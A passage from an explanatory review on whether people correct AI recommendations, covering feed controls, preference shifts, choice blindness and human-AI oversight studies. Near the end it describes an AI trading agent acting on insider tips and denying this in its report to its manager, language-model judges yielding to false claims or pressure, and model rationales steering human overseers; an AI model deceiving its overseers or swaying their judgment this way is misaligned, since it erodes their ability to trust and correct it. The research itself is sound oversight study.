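These methods work least well when the algorithm predicts the wrong thing. In most of these studies, the algorithm predicted roughly the same outcome that the researchers used to score the overrides. The studies are therefore a fair test of whether people correct prediction errors, but not of whether they correct a misaligned ranking. Suppose a hiring test predicts how long people will stay, but the firm most needs people who are good with customers. A manager who overrules the test to hire someone friendly but likely to leave soon would be serving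 the firm well, yet a study that measured only length of employment would count that as a bad hire.

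## Do feed controls give users the recommendations they ask for?

Someone who clicks "Not interested" under a video usually wants the whole feed to change, not just that video removed. Unlike a judge's override of a risk score, which decides one defendant's case and leaves the score as it was, the click corrects a system that will rank again within seconds. Whether the feed changes as the user wants depends on what the system does with the click.

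### How a correction reaches the next list

Recommenders commonly score an item by adding up several predictions about it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, write the score of item i for user u as

score(u, i) = Σ w_k · f_k(u, i).

Each f_k is a signal, such as the predicted chance that the user will like the item or comment on it, and w_k is the weight the platform gives that signal. Platforms usually choose the weights by trying different values on groups of users and comparing the results.

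A "Not interested" click can lower the predictions for similar items or be added to the ranking score as a separate signal. Either way, other signals in the score can outweigh it. Suppose predicted engagement gives a gossip video 0.60 and a history video 0.50, and the user has asked for more history. Adding 0.05 for matching the request leaves the gossip video first, by 0.60 to 0.55, while adding 0.20 puts the history video first, by 0.70 to 0.60. The system has recorded the request in both cases, but the user sees a change only with the larger weight.

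The effect of clicking a feedback button can also fade, because each video the user watches afterwards gives the system new evidence, and people watch videos far more often than they click the button.

### YouTube's buttons

The largest independent test of such buttons is *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study of YouTube for the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for user control online. Mozilla randomly assigned volunteers to six groups. In five of them, a browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to the videos that volunteers saw. Pressing it sent YouTube one of the site's own feedback signals in four of these groups. In the fifth, a placebo group, it sent nothing, which showed how many similar videos YouTube would have recommended anyway. The sixth group had no button.

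A recommendation counted as unwanted if it resembled a video the person had already rejected, as judged by research assistants and a similarity model. With 22,722 participants, Mozilla got these results:

| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

One participant removed from their history a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week, but similar medical stories kept appearing for at least three months.

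YouTube disputed the test. Its spokeswoman said the controls don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers, according to The Hill's *Dislike button has little impact on YouTube recommendations*. On this account, the buttons may have worked as the company intended. But a user who rejects a video because of its subject wants something the button wasn't meant to provide, and the label "Not interested" doesn't make this clear. Mozilla recommended labels that describe a control's effect rather than the signal it sends.

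*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reports a very different figure for the same button, from an audit run in the same period, in August 2022. Software ran YouTube accounts that each watched 40 videos on one of four political or anti-religious topics, then repeatedly used a single method to get rid of that topic. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average. No method significantly reduced the topic's recommendations in the sidebar beside a playing video, although watching the topic had not added many there either.

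Much of the difference between 11% and 88% probably comes from how the accounts were used. Liu and colleagues' accounts rejected a video from the unwanted topic whenever they found one on the homepage, and did nothing else. Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube normally, so they could reject one medical story and watch another the next day. The percentages also measure different things, because Liu and colleagues defined a topic by lists of channels, while Mozilla judged similarity to individual videos. Together, the results suggest that the button can clear a topic from the homepage for someone who uses it persistently and never watches the topic again, but does much less for an ordinary user.

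Many people don't use "Not interested". In a survey of 300 American adults by Liu and colleagues, 44% did not know it existed. Those who knew about it thought it less effective than "Don't recommend channel". Mozilla also found it less effective, but the audit found it more effective.

### When users return to a topic

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested what happens when someone stops rejecting a topic. They ran accounts on TikTok's mobile app and built up an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. They then copied each account's viewing history to several new accounts to compare how the feed responded to different behaviour from the same user. For 200 videos, some copies skipped everything, while others watched videos on the topic and marked them "Not interested". For the next 200, half of these copies went back to watching videos on the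 topic, without marking them "Not interested".

Skipping and selecting "Not interested" both reduced recommendations on the topic, and "Not interested" usually reduced them more. But once the accounts resumed watching, the topic dominated many of their feeds again. This happened more often with cooking and fitness than with sports betting.

Such a relapse is not always a failure of the control. A person who goes back to cooking videos may like cooking again, while someone trying to give up betting may watch a betting clip in a weak moment and still want such clips kept out of the feed. The viewing record looks the same in both cases, so a system that treats the latest behaviour as the best evidence will serve the first person but undo the second person's correction.

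Audits that use artificial accounts have their own weaknesses. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reran earlier audits after three years and found that the situation had changed considerably. It also reports that watching had the strongest effect on recommendations, and that TikTok may ignore explicit actions in some audit set-ups. An audit can therefore underestimate what a button does for a real person.

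Real users also steer their feeds without buttons. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 people, mostly aged 18 to 25, about Chinese platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. They sorted what people did into three kinds of feedback:

- Explicit feedback states a preference directly. For example, 21 participants marked posts "Not interested".
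- Intentional implicit feedback is ordinary behaviour that people use to send a message. Twenty skipped posts to discourage similar ones, and 19 searched for a topic to bring more of it into their feed.
- Unintentional implicit feedback is behaviour with no such purpose, such as saving a recipe to cook later.

A platform records the same search whether the user wants to change their feed or look up a single fact. One participant searched for exam centres and then received posts about good-luck rituals for exams, which made her anxious. Another, who had often searched for one anime series, kept getting posts about it even after moving on to a different series and searching for that instead. Two participants said they often had to reject content several times before the platform showed them much less of it. The interviews took place in 2022 and 2023 and show what users noticed and believed,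 not how the algorithms worked.

### Asking in words

A written request can carry information that a click can't. A click rejects one video, but a sentence can say that the user enjoys political discussion and dislikes insults. The difficulty is connecting the sentence to a system that ranks millions of items. Carroll and colleagues do this by adding a term to the score:

score(u, i, r) = score(u, i) + w_control · v(u, i, r).

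Here r is the request, and v estimates how satisfied the user would be with item i given that request. A language model could estimate v directly, but it would have to judge every item in the catalogue for each new request. CTRL-Rec avoids this in four steps:

1. Language models write many sample requests for users in a film-rating data set, and judge how well particular films satisfy them. This produced 220,000 examples.
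2. The researchers train two embedding models on these judgements. One turns the user and request into a vector, and the other does the same for each film. Multiplying the vectors together approximates the language model's judgement.
3. The system computes all the film vectors in advance. When a request arrives, it needs only one new vector, which it can compare with the whole catalogue.
4. The result joins the other signals in the ranking. In practice, Carroll and colleagues got better results by ranking the films separately by engagement and by request, then combining the two positions.

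Because the comparison covers the whole catalogue, the request can bring in films that the engagement model would never have shortlisted.

The researchers tested how far requests could move a list by picking random pairs of users and trying to make one user's top ten resemble the other's. They first found a good combination of genre and decade filters. A language model that could see the target list then wrote requests to bring the first list closer to it, with up to three tries from each starting point. The requests removed about 30% to 45% of the distance left after filtering. This measure resembles the share of the gap closed, but it tracks similarity to a target list rather than value to a person. Real users also can't see their ideal list when they write requests.

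Carroll and colleagues then tested the system with 19 users of Letterboxd, a website for rating films. Each spent eight minutes looking for recommendations with genre and decade filters, and eight minutes with the filters plus written requests. The ratings are averages on a seven-point scale:

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
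| Control over recommendations | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Recommended films already watched | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |

The differences in effort and in films marked "Interested" were not statistically significant. The others were.

Nineteen people are enough to detect a large difference when each tries both versions, so the result for ease of expression is fairly convincing. But a sample this small could easily miss a moderate fall in engagement, so it can't show that requests leave engagement unchanged. Participants were also film enthusiasts, some recruited through personal connections, and the alternative was a pair of filters that could hardly express "something like *Dune*". The eight-minute test was also too short to show whether a request still works a month later.

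The researchers set w_control, the weight on requests, at 0.995, which seems to have left the engagement ranking with very little influence. A company that earns money from viewing time might choose a much lower value. The study shows that a ranking can follow a written request when its designers let the request dominate, but it doesn't show how much of this benefit would remain on a commercial platform.

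### Editing a profile is not the same as changing the ranking

Some recommenders keep a written description of the user's tastes and let the user edit it. Seeing the edited text can give the impression that the edit worked, whether or not the recommendations changed. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) tested how such edits affect rankings. They generated profiles from people's film ratings, added a sentence asking for more or less of a feature, and compared the order of 100 films before and after. Half of the films had the feature, which was either a genre or a content warning such as "the dog dies".

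The measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen film with the feature ranks above a randomly chosen film without it. When a language model scored the films, asking for more of a feature raised this chance by 4.8 percentage points on average, and asking for less lowered it by 2.7 points. Both effects were statistically significant across 940 tests, but a user might not notice either. Asking to avoid films in which the dog dies lowered the chance by only 0.1 points.

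With a ranker that compared embeddings of the profile and the film descriptions, asking for less of something *raised* its chance of ranking higher by 4.7 points. This is probably because "the user does not want to see mystery films" contains the word "mystery", which brings the profile's vector closer to those of mystery films. CTRL-Rec also uses embeddings, but trains them on judgements of whether a film satisfies the request, which should reduce this problem.

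Much of the weakness came from the language model lacking information about which films had the feature. When Zhou and colleagues supplied this information, asking for less lowered the chance by 16.8 points instead of 2.7. They used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, so a more recent one might identify more of the films without help.

Meta has measured the effect of edits on a working platform. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows Instagram and Facebook users a list of their inferred interests and lets them add or suppress entries. The system stores these edits separately from its inferences, and later inferences can't overwrite them. An edit therefore stands until the user changes it, whereas later viewing can outweigh a click.

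Users said that about 88.5% of the interests they saw were accurate. Of those they rejected, 41% reflected things they had watched but weren't interested in. A person can quickly correct this kind of mistake once the list is visible, but the ranking may not use the entries even when they are accurate.

Guo and colleagues at Meta therefore checked people's feeds and found that, on average, users received a matching video on the same day for 79.6% of the interests they had just added. That figure overstates the effect of the edit, because Instagram would have shown some matching videos anyway. In a randomised test, the parts of the system that act on edits accounted for 33.5 percentage points. This implies that about 46% of new interests would have received a match without them, but the estimate is rough because the two tests define a match slightly differently.

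The same test suggests that changing the feed's order alone may not be enough, because a ranking boost can't help a video that never becomes a candidate. The researchers removed parts of the system one after another. Removing the temporary ranking boost for new interests lowered the result by 8.7 points, removing reserved places near the top of the feed lowered it by another 11.1, and removing the dedicated search for matching videos lowered it by a further 13.7. The exact split depends on the order of removal.

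It seems harder to show that feed controls can remove a topic. An additional filter reduced the same-day reappearance of suppressed interests by 11.8% compared with the existing filter. Because that figure is relative, it doesn't measure how often people still saw what they had asked not to see.

One matching video a day is also limited evidence that users got what they wanted. People liked 11.55% of the videos that matched their declared interests and 9.90% of other recommendations, but they spent 10% less time on each matching video and skipped matching videos slightly more often. If the ordinary ranking gives viewing time a large weight, requested videos may need a continued boost to stay in the feed. Meta was measuring its own product, and the comparison of likes and viewing time was not randomised.

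### Reordering the feed from outside

A browser extension can rerank a feed without the platform's help. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues did this for 1,256 users of X over ten days of the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the extension changed how prominently they appeared. Reducing people's exposure to these posts warmed their feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and increasing it cooled them by about the same amount.

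The experiment shows that reordering a real feed can have measurable effects outside it, including on attitudes that may shape what people later want to see. It doesn't show that users got a feed closer to their own objectives, because the researchers chose which posts to move.

The results of this kind of tool depend on the instructions it is given. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had three language models reorder YouTube's recommendations to suit real viewing histories. When instructed only to personalise, the models made the lists more relevant but politically narrower. Two of the models also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up for people who had watched such material before. Adding instructions to diversify the list and demote those videos greatly reduced the problem with all three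 models, and the lists remained more relevant than YouTube's own. This was an offline test, so no users saw the new lists or said which they preferred.

### Updating an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) explains why a system might need repeated correction. In its model, a person values several features of the world, but the AI's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the AI eventually has to reduce some features to increase others. Reducing an omitted feature doesn't lower the AI's score on its objective, so continued optimisation pushes the omitted features towards their minimum. The paper gives conditions under which the total value to the person then falls without limit, however much the included features increase.

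Suppose a feed shows 100 posts, each either an entertaining clip or news from a friend, and its value to the user is the number of clips multiplied by the number of posts from friends. The system's objective counts only clips. Going from 30 clips to 50 raises the feed's value to the user from 2,100 to 2,500, but that value falls to 900 at 90 clips and to zero at 100. Optimising the incomplete objective helps at first, so early satisfaction is poor evidence that it is safe to continue.

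Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updating the objective can prevent the collapse. If the user notices the balance at 50 clips and adds posts from friends to the objective, the system can stop there. This works only if the system changes things gradually, the user recognises which features now need more or less emphasis, the updates come before the system has gone too far, and the system adopts the new objective. Another remedy in the paper is for the system to leave features outside its objective unchanged, but it must be able to monitor them.

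Current controls meet these conditions only in part. A feed changes gradually, and users can correct it many times. But they see only the posts the feed shows them, so someone whose friends' news has disappeared may not realise how much they are missing. Updates are also uneven, because the system learns from every video watched, while many users never use the controls. Most controls also add a signal to the existing objective without replacing it, so the platform still predicts engagement and decides how much weight to give that signal.

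A user's request can leave out part of their objective. Someone who adds "painting" to their interests doesn't want a feed of only painting, just as the anime fan didn't want endless posts about one series. CLEAR therefore tracks how much of each interest a user has recently seen and shows less of it when they have seen a lot. In a six-day randomised test of a faster version of this tracking, Meta's measure of days on which one interest flooded the feed fell by 15.4%.

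CLEAR's lasting edits come closest to the updating that the theory calls for, but they cover only topics. Zhou and colleagues mention, but did not test, a different kind of request, "do not encourage me to watch more than two movies per week". A list of interests has no obvious place for this limit, and a platform that followed it would have to accept less viewing.

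## Can a ranking change what the user wants?

The share of the gap closed compares the AI's choice, the corrected choice and the best option on a single objective. This assumes that the user's objective doesn't change while they look at the list. Anchoring can shift a person's estimate of a fact, such as a borrower's risk of default. A ranking might also change how much the person cares about each fact, and someone whose preferences have shifted towards the AI's ranking may see nothing to correct.

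### Learning about options and valuing them differently

Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, tried to separate these effects in a randomised trial. It concerned Medicare Part D, the American programme through which older people buy subsidised drug insurance from private companies. In late 2016, participants in California could choose from 22 plans. The researchers invited 29,451 patients of a medical group, and randomly assigned the 1,185 who enrolled to one of three groups:

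- The control group got links to public resources, including the government's own plan finder.
- The information group saw a list of plans showing what each would cost them, given the drugs they took, and the government's quality rating out of five stars.
- The advice group saw the same list with a score out of 100 for each plan, and the label "recommended for you" on the top three.

The algorithm calculated the score from the cost and the star rating, which were already on the screen, so the score added only a judgement about how much quality should count against cost. The information and advice groups both saw the highest-scoring plans first, so the order can't explain a difference between the two groups.

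The researchers model the value of a plan to a person as a weighted sum of its features:

value of plan = Σ (weight × feature).

*Learning* changes what people believe about the features, while *interpretation* changes how much weight they give each feature. If people's choices change when they see the facts alone, they must have been unsure about the features. If their choices change again when the score is added, they must also have been unsure how much the features mattered to them.

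In the control group, 28% of people switched plans. The advice raised this by 8 percentage points, while information alone raised it by a statistically insignificant 1 point. The advice group's choices also cut their expected yearly costs by $94 more than the control group's did. The information group's choices cut them by $59 more than the control group's, but neither that figure nor its difference from the advice group's was statistically significant.

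The model of individual choices gives clearer evidence of interpretation. Judging by their choices, people in the information group would have paid $740 for an extra star, compared with $483 in the advice group. The weights on cost, stars and one of three insurance brands differed significantly between the groups.

The dollar figures are hard to take literally, because the average person would have spent only $843 a year under the plan with the highest score. The choices may also have other explanations. Participants who didn't know how the algorithm calculated the score may have assumed that it reflected extra facts about the plans, so they were still learning. Others may have picked a labelled plan to save effort. In the model, both groups would appear to care less about stars.

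Bundorf and colleagues kept the distinction between the two channels in the 2024 *Management Science* version. Their trial shows that a score can change choices without adding facts. But it covered only one year's choice, so it can't show whether people kept valuing quality less.

### When AI changes the information

Even learning can lead users away from what they want if the information is skewed. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original product reviews or language models' summaries of them. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the originals.

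The researchers chose summaries that had greatly changed the review's sentiment, for example from negative to positive. The models changed the sentiment in 26.5% of all the summaries they tested, so the average effect on shoppers would be smaller than 32 points. The models were also small or old by current standards, and the shoppers didn't spend any money.

This experiment changed what people believed about the headphones, but probably not what they wanted from a pair. Reading the original review could correct those beliefs, though a shopper has little reason to look at it if the summary doesn't mention the faults.

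### Following advice without believing it

People may also follow a recommendation because departing from it could leave them worse off. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this with a choice between a safe and a risky action, such as detaining or releasing a defendant.

Let c₁ be the cost of detaining someone who would have behaved well, and c₂ the cost of releasing someone who goes on to offend. A judge who wants to minimise the expected cost releases the defendant if the probability of an offence is no higher than

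c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

Now suppose the algorithm recommends detention, and the judge expects an additional personal cost, Δ, if she releases the defendant and he offends. She will then release him only if the probability is no higher than

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ).

If all three losses are equal, the threshold for detention falls from one half to one third. A judge who puts the risk at 40% after taking the recommendation into account will therefore detain the defendant, even though she believes release is the better decision.

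McLaughlin and Spiess prove that increasing Δ never makes people less likely to follow the recommendation and never improves the result, as measured by the original costs. When Δ is very large, people depart from the recommendation only when they are certain. The result can then be worse than with no recommendation, because people stop acting on information the algorithm lacks. If Δ is zero, a recommendation that people interpret correctly can't make the expected result worse.

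Institutions may penalize a mistake more heavily when the person went against the recommendation. A doctor who ignores a recommended test and misses a disease may have more to explain than one who followed the advice. This pressure is often one-sided, because nobody finds out whether a detained defendant would have behaved well. The penalty may also be psychological. If people treat the recommended option as a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains, a bad result hurts more when the recommended option would have avoided it.

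Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found field evidence in the Kentucky bail research described earlier, where only the recommendations changed. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which Albright argues is because they lowered judges' liability for mistakes. Angelova and colleagues found a pre-election shift towards detention recommendations, which also fits the model, with the election raising Δ.

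In this model, the judge's view of a good outcome never changes. Without the recommendation, she would no longer have her reason to detain the man with a 40% risk. A real change in values could outlast the recommendation. A study could tell the two apart by having people choose again later, without the score, but the insurance trial did not do this. Some of its participants may have followed the "recommended for you" label because they expected to regret ignoring it.

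### Defending a choice one did not make

Both explanations assume that people know what they chose and why. Experiments on *choice blindness* test this assumption by secretly replacing a person's choice with the option they rejected, then asking them to explain it. In the original 2005 experiment, by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, people chose between photographs of faces. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), they noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave confident reasons for choices they had never made. In a 2012 experiment by Hall and colleagues on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

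Later studies have repeated the effect, but the detection rate depends on the task and on when the researchers ask:

- In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones, including swaps they reported only afterwards.
- In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, people detected 41% of 264 changes to their ratings of how sympathetic someone was.
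- In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, people detected 19% of changes to their identification decisions at once, but 61% at some point.
- In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents detected about 10% at once, but more than half in retrospect. Younger and older children detected at least half at once in most conditions.

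The large gaps between immediate and later detection suggest that some people notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) argue from behaviour and changes in pupil size that many participants do notice the swap. Some may suspect a mistake but hesitate to contradict the experimenter. Others may only weakly remember a choice that hardly mattered to them.

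Silence alone therefore doesn't show that a preference has changed. People's later choices are better evidence. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people have shown a stronger preference for the swapped-in option within seconds. Wu cites later experiments in which false feedback about faces affected people's subsequent choices, and in which reversing their answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions.

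Wu tested choice blindness in the kind of feedback that developers use to train language models. Fifty people read pairs of AI answers and picked the better one. In four of each person's 20 trials, Wu showed the rejected answer on the next page, under a heading that identified it as their selection, and asked them to justify the choice. Participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none. One participant picked an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, but after the swap they praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it confused Lucifer with a planet.

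Nine people who hadn't objected to any of the swaps later described them in a questionnaire, so here too some people probably stayed silent out of politeness or indifference. Wu's system also recorded each choice before showing the swap, so the swaps did not corrupt the feedback. The result shows that people held many of these preferences loosely, but the preferences may not have changed.

Replacing the people with AI judges wouldn't necessarily make the feedback more stable. Wu told 15 language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, that they had chosen the answer they had actually rejected. Nine almost always objected, but they could reread their own earlier explanation. Without that explanation, one model, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the false claim 52% of the time, up from 1.5%. When Wu described the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, the median model changed its choice in 91%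 of cases.

Ranking systems don't normally swap people's choices, but many describe users' tastes back to them, as Meta does with its list of inferred interests. Users rate the list as highly accurate, but choice blindness is a reason to be cautious about those ratings. Someone who sees "gardening" on the list may think of reasons why it fits, even if they had little interest in gardening before.

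### Which preferences are the user's own?

If a ranked list can change what a user values, an evaluator might judge a correction by the preferences the user had before seeing the list, those they had afterwards, or those they would endorse on reflection. These standards can lead to different judgments even when everyone knows the facts.

Suppose a woman is choosing between three insurance plans. Plan A costs $800 a year and has three stars, plan B costs $1,200 and has four, and plan C costs $1,800 and has five. The AI ranks plan A first. Before seeing the ranked list, she would have paid $700 a year for each extra star. The list emphasises cost, and after reading it she would pay $500. She rejects A and chooses B. Months later, after thinking about what good service has been worth to her over the years, she settles on $300 per star.

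| Preferences used | Value of a star | Best plan | Effect of changing A to B | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the list | $700 | C | $300 gain | 0.75 |
| After the list | $500 | B | $100 gain | 1 |
| On reflection | $300 | A | $100 loss | no gap to close |

Whether the user corrected the AI well depends on which of her preferences we use to judge. Her correction stopped short of the plan she wanted earlier, but it matched her later preferences perfectly. Her reflective preferences favored leaving the AI's choice alone.

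Using the earlier preferences protects users from a system that changes their wishes to suit its own ranking. But it also counts the change as a loss when someone discovers a love of jazz through a recommendation and stops choosing the music they used to prefer. There may also be no settled earlier preference to go back to. Wu draws on a long line of psychological research holding that people often construct preferences when asked for them.

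An advantage of judging by the later preferences is that the user has to live with the result. But by this standard, anyone who can see all the options and chooses what they currently want will close the whole gap, regardless of how they came to want it. A system that persuaded every user to want its top item would therefore appear perfectly aligned.

Bundorf and colleagues faced this problem when they estimated the benefit of their advice. Using the preferences inferred from the advice group, they calculated that people would lose an average of $82 a year by choosing as the control group did. That figure could not have been negative, because they compared each choice with the best plan under those same preferences. They acknowledge that the calculation assumes the advice group's preferences are the ones that matter. They also compared plans by cost alone, which avoids the assumption but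 gives no value to quality or a trusted brand.

Reflective preferences avoid some of these problems, since a person can keep a new taste and reject one that they think came from a sales pitch. But they are much harder to measure, because the answer may depend on how long the person reflects, what they read and who asks. A researcher could record people's preferences before they see a list, explain afterward how the ranking worked, and ask again some weeks after the first survey. Even then, people might endorse the AI's choices because they have grown used to them.

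The choice of standard could matter for many people. Bundorf and colleagues simulated the choices of everyone they had invited, using the preferences inferred from each of the three groups. The three simulated choices and the algorithm's top-scored plan were all the same for only 13% of people. This low figure overstates how much the three sets of preferences differ, because the algorithm's plan also had to match, and its score ignored brands, which participants valued highly.

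## Do people correct the ranked answers of current language models?

The studies below gave people questions that have a right answer, along with a language model's suggested answers. We can therefore judge a correction without deciding which of the user's preferences should count. These studies test whether people correct a model's mistakes, but the model never ranked its answers by a goal other than the user's.

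Language models also differ from the risk scores that judges and call workers saw, which were only numbers. A language model can give a reason for every answer on its list, including the wrong ones.

### Two suggestions from GPT-5-mini

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected 1,886 questions from nine existing tests. Some needed specialist knowledge or a web search, some needed close reading of a long story, and some asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of the model OpenAI released in August 2025, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. That answer was right 68.9% of the time, excluding one test that was very easy for the model. The majority answer from online workers was right 49.9% of the time.

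The researchers then picked out the questions on which the model was least confident, roughly the bottom tenth of each test. A new group of 46 workers saw the model's two likeliest answers to these questions, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. The main comparison covers 122 questions:

| Questions | Person alone | Person with two suggestions | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 122 | 28.4% | 38.3% | 37.7% |
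| 46 that the AI got right | 43.5% | 60.9% | 100% |
| 76 that the AI got wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | 0% |

The suggestions raised people's accuracy by about ten points, but people who had them were hardly more accurate than the model alone. When each person's answer is counted separately, correction closed about 1% of the gap between the model's accuracy and a perfect score. When the researchers instead took a majority vote on each question, the assisted workers got 47 questions right and the model got 46.

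Most of the improvement came from questions the model got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. Where the model was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. With only 76 questions, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of two points to a gain of 13. The suggestions may have helped on these questions, but there is little evidence that people used them to find the model's mistakes.

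Workers adopted one of the model's two suggestions 77% of the time when its usual answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they were a little selective, much like the students in Skitka's flight simulator. When the usual answer was wrong, one of the suggestions could still be right, so 22% of the answers that followed a suggestion were correct. Workers who rejected both suggestions were right 28.9% of the time.

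### When a suggestion is easy to check

Xu and colleagues also read questions where the suggestions had or had not changed the majority's answer. They concluded that a suggestion helps when checking it takes less effort than working out the answer alone. On questions about long stories, individual accuracy rose from 35.4% to 54.2%. A reader who has missed a detail in a long story can look for it once someone has suggested what it might be.

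Other questions, such as evaluating a long chain of nested true-or-false statements, were tedious but manageable for a careful person. People could avoid this work by accepting a wrong suggestion. On 15 questions, neither suggestion was right and the assisted majority answered incorrectly, although the unassisted majority had been right. On 18 others, neither suggestion was right but the assisted majority still answered correctly.

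People also passed over correct suggestions on 20 questions. In some of the logic and science questions among these, the right answer was often the second suggestion, which the researchers took as a sign that people anchor on the first. But the model presumably rated the first suggestion as more likely, so the explanation for it may also have been more convincing. Separating the effect of position from that of content would require shuffling the suggestions.

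### Three suggestions in random order

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) draws 3,957 questions from eight data sets on tasks that resemble supervising AI systems. Workers checked facts, judged whether an AI's message was deceptive, or decided whether a household robot should carry out an instruction. In July and August 2026, 416 online workers gave 35,613 judgements. The most common answer among three workers counted as a committee's answer.

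In one version of the task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed up to three answers, each with a short rationale. The screen showed the answers in random order and hid the model's ranking and confidence. The table compares committees with and without this help. The researchers grouped the questions by whether Sonnet had answered them correctly in a separate test. The second and last rows are calculated from their published figures.

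| | Unassisted committee | Committee with Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Right where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Right where Sonnet was right | 76% | 84% |
| Right overall | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Share of the gap closed | −0.08 | −0.10 |

Sonnet alone answered 65.3% of the questions correctly, slightly more than either kind of committee. The committees' overall accuracy barely changed, so researchers who reported only that figure would have concluded that the suggestions made no difference.

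Shi and colleagues use two quantities that show what changed. The *opportunity*, Ω, is the share of questions on which the committee is right and the AI is wrong. The *risk*, R, is the share on which the AI is right and the committee is wrong. If the committee's answer always replaces the AI's, then

share of the gap closed = (Ω − R) / (share of questions the AI gets wrong).

For unassisted committees, Ω was 12.7% and R was 15.5%. With the suggestions, Ω fell to about 7.1% and R to about 10.7%. People disagreed with the model less often both when they were wrong to do so and when they were right, and the two changes nearly cancelled out.

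The loss matters more if an organisation can choose between the committee's answer and Sonnet's. Someone who always knew which to trust would have closed 37% of the gap if the committees were unassisted, but only 21% if they were assisted. Donahue and colleagues' model predicts this loss when people anchor on an algorithm's ranking.

On the robot questions, unassisted committees judged unsafe detailed plans correctly 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for committees that had seen Sonnet's suggestions. The suggestions improved accuracy on safe plans.

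Some of the overall decline has a simpler cause. Sonnet could search the web when it took the test alone, but not when it advised the workers. On factual questions that call for a search, the suggestions lowered the committees' accuracy by 26.3 points. Workers probably received worse advice on these questions than Sonnet's test score implies. Accepting it was still a mistake if they could have searched for themselves, but the researchers don't know how many workers searched.

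The advice also helped in some cases, raising accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when the law or medicine calls for treating groups of people differently.

### How people find the model's favourite without seeing the ranking

Shi and colleagues looked separately at cases where Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another listed answer was right. Among workers who chose a listed answer, only 11% picked the right one on Liar's Bench, a set of questions about deceptive messages, and 16% did on Attune, a set of questions about which of two replies a user preferred.

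The order of the answers can't explain a figure as low as 11%. Both data sets have only two possible answers, and these were shown in random order, so a worker who always chose the first, or always the second, would have been right about half the time. The model's stated confidence can't explain it either, because nobody saw it.

The rationales may have revealed which answer Sonnet favored, even though the ranking no longer did. In one question, workers judged whether an AI trading agent's report to its manager was deceptive. The agent had bought shares after several insider tips, and its report mentioned the tips but denied acting on them directly. The data set's answer is "no", because the report discloses the tips. Sonnet gave "yes" a probability of more than 80%. Its rationale for "yes" was that the agent was trying to obscure the real basis for the trade, while its rationale for "no"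 mentioned only a partial disclosure. The three workers who saw the rationales all answered "yes", but they were less confident than the three unassisted workers, who had all answered "no".

Hiding the scores doesn't necessarily hide the model's preference, because a model tends to produce better arguments for the answer it favours, and a reader can notice the difference without seeing a number. For example, a worker choosing between a firm accusation and a hesitant defence can infer which one the model ranked higher.

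Workers might also have made many of the same mistakes without help. A question that misleads Sonnet may mislead people too, and unassisted committees were right on only 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Measuring how much the list contributed to these mistakes would require comparing the 11% with the accuracy of unassisted workers on the same questions. The list probably contributed something, because the suggestions lowered accuracy on Liar's Bench as a whole by 6.2 points.

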